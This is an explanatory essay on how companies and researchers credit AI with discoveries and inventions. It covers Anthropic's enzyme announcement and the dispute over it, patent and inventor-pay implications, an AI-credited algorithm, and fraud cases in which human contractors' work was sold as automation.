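Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares several ways Anthropic has described its scientists' part in the discovery. In the announcement, the company said their involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the discovery was "mostly, though not entirely," Claude's. In the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), the company's scientists wrote that the search ran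 "without human intervention" but that they directed the later analysis, with Claude writing and running the code.

These accounts differ mainly in which stage they cover, but the simplest one spread most widely. The subheading of *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), in Smithsonian magazine, credits the AI with making the discovery "mostly on its own". A news item listed by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026), credits the AI in its headline and Anthropic's biologists in its first sentence.

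Anthropic had been more modest when it announced two research partnerships in February. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool, who helps lead Anthropic's life sciences work, envisaged agents taking over slow tasks so that people could make the discoveries. The change since then may simply reflect better models. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the agents had taken a broad direction and then decided for themselves what mattered. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thought such systems handled "grunt work" well if specialists directed them, and pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up two-thirds of the report's six authors.

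### The Copenhagen team's unpublished work

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, told the New York Times that his team already knew about the system (republished in the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He said they had been studying these enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had published none of this, but they regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it.

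Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. In CNN's *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he called Claude's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's. But he did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately copied the work, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The Turkish newspaper Sabah went further than he did, using the words "stolen scientific discovery" in its headline, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026).

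Anthropic told the New York Times that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. It did not reply to CNN's request for comment. Its statement to the Times doesn't contradict Mestre's main claim, since his team could have seen the repeats first without publishing anything. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Outsiders can't check whether the two findings match until the Copenhagen team publishes.

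Mestre has since stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. AI companies that want researchers as customers therefore take a risk when they claim discoveries in those researchers' fields.

### Losing priority and losing pay

Mestre could lose scientific priority, the recognition that goes to whoever reports a finding first. A researcher who comes second may have to publish in a less prestigious journal, and a young one may find it harder to get a grant or a permanent job. But Mestre doesn't work for Anthropic, so it never owed him inventor pay, a bonus or a promotion. He would also have lost priority if Anthropic's biologists had found the repeats by hand and taken all the credit.

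Mestre could lose money if his team had a patentable invention. An announcement by anyone normally prevents a later European patent on the same thing. American law makes an exception for a year if the information came from the inventor, directly or indirectly. His team might therefore still get an American patent if Claude had learned of the repeats from his drafts, but not if Anthropic had found them independently. Danish universities that take over a researcher's invention owe the researcher reasonable pay, so he could lose that payment if the team lost the patent. This doesn't matter for now, because a stretch of natural DNA with no known function isn't patentable in Europe or the United States.

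The employees who could have lost credit to Claude were Anthropic's own scientists. The technical report lists all six as authors, so they can still cite the work when they look for another job. As employees of a private American company, they have no general right to inventor pay. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic saved money on them by crediting Claude.

The publicity might have harmed Anthropic more if the result had been patentable. A competitor would quote the report's title to argue that no person had conceived the invention. Yoon and colleagues also used records of the agents' sessions to show that Claude noticed the repeats by examining the DNA itself. Those records support the press release but would weaken a claim that a human was the inventor. However, a valuable patent would probably cover a tool that scientists later developed from the enzyme, and they could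 be its inventors. A biology company can therefore credit an AI with an early lead at little risk. Crediting an AI with the chassis is riskier for the carmaker because the AI's output is the product.

### Researchers who credit the AI themselves

Some researchers credit an AI although they have no AI product to sell. In 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees. It finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points in a network, without making random choices and in time proportional to the network's size. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that an OpenAI model had "entirely generated" the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual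 intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

OpenAI gets the same kind of publicity from this as Anthropic got from its announcement, but the statement is more convincing because its authors gave up credit they could have claimed. They kept their authorship of the paper, though, and they also protected their reputations, since colleagues who later learned about the AI might have accused them of taking credit for its ideas.

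Such candour would put any patent on the result at risk. An algorithm on its own usually can't be patented, but a telecommunications company might try to patent a router that uses this one and name the three researchers as inventors. In an American lawsuit, a competitor's lawyer could use their statement to challenge the oaths they signed as inventors, because checking someone else's idea or explaining it more clearly doesn't make a person its inventor.

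Simplifying the algorithm might qualify the three as inventors. If they had removed a step and the patent claimed the shorter version, they could say that they had conceived the feature that made it new. They might have a stronger case in Germany, where the court in the *DABUS* case thought that checking and selecting an AI's results might be enough. The word "minimal" also allows for some human contribution, but they would have to explain what it covered, perhaps years later.

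*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zindulka and colleagues in which people often forgot whether they or an AI had produced something, especially when both had worked on it. The paper adds that even a complete log may not show who thought of framing a problem in a certain way. Researchers who want to be honest without giving up a valid claim should therefore be specific when they publish. A statement such as "The AI proposed the method, and we replaced its third step" credits the AI and records the human contribution. An employee who writes "The AI did it" could lose her inventor pay, even if she only meant to be modest.

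### People sold as AI

Some companies have credited an AI with work that people did. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. Nate offered to complete a purchase on any shopping website after a single tap. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

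The alleged victims are the investors, who lost nearly everything when Nate ran out of money in 2023. Customers were misled too, but they generally got what they had ordered. The contractors aren't part of the fraud charge, and prosecutors don't accuse the company of failing to pay them.

Calling its contractors AI made Nate's business look as if it could grow without hiring more people, which is what investors were paying for. It didn't reduce the contractors' wages, which Nate had to pay because its AI didn't work, so wages can't explain such a scheme. If Nate had paid 300 contractors $500 a month each, the total would have been $1.8 million a year, less than a twentieth of what investors put in.

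The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a similar case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had claimed its system removed the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders placed through its own version needed human help. Presto had also failed to disclose that an earlier version ran on another company's technology. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. The SEC brought the case to protect investors, but the claim also mattered to restaurants, because those that want to save on staff will pay more for software that really replaces them.

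Neither group of hidden workers appears to have lost a legal claim that depends on credit. Someone who types in an address or corrects a burger order hasn't invented anything or created a work protected by copyright, and the contractors were still owed whatever their contracts promised. They did lose recognition, and probably some bargaining power. Nate couldn't have filled its orders without them, which would normally help workers ask for more money. But contractors who don't know what the company has told its investors can't know how much their silence is worth. They would also have trouble convincing a later employer that they had done work credited to a well-known AI.

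Hidden creative workers would have more to lose. Suppose an app sells "AI-generated" logos that freelancers actually draw. The label doesn't change who drew them, so a freelancer who hasn't signed away her copyright still owns it. But her name appears nowhere, so in Germany, for example, she can't rely on the presumption that the person named on a work is its author. She also has no credit to show her next client. The app's customers lose out too, because a business that believes its logo has no human author may not try to stop anyone from copying it.

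### Advertising or saving on pay

These cases are good evidence that companies credit AI to advertise, but not that they do it to avoid paying workers. Anthropic owed its scientists no statutory inventor pay, and Nate and Presto still needed people to do the work. Khanna, Putterman and Song had neither motive. They said an AI had the main ideas because it did, and the same reason may explain much of what Anthropic said.

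But public cases are a biased sample. A company that credits its AI for publicity has to tell everyone, whereas one that does so to save on inventor pay only has to tell the employee, her manager and perhaps an arbitration board. Journalists and securities regulators are much more likely to notice the first kind, so the lack of well-known cases of the second kind is only weak evidence that they are rare.

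A company's other documents can help show whether it credits an AI to advertise or to save on pay. If it credits the AI in a press release but names the engineer on the patent application and pays her, it is probably advertising. It is probably trying to save on pay if it says nothing in public and first mentions the AI when she asks for her money.

A company's motive for crediting its AI matters less to the engineer than how the company later uses the statement. A marketing department may write that "our AI designed this chassis" without considering inventor pay, and the legal department may find the sentence two years later and use it against her. She should therefore ask to see such announcements before publication and object in writing if they leave out her part.
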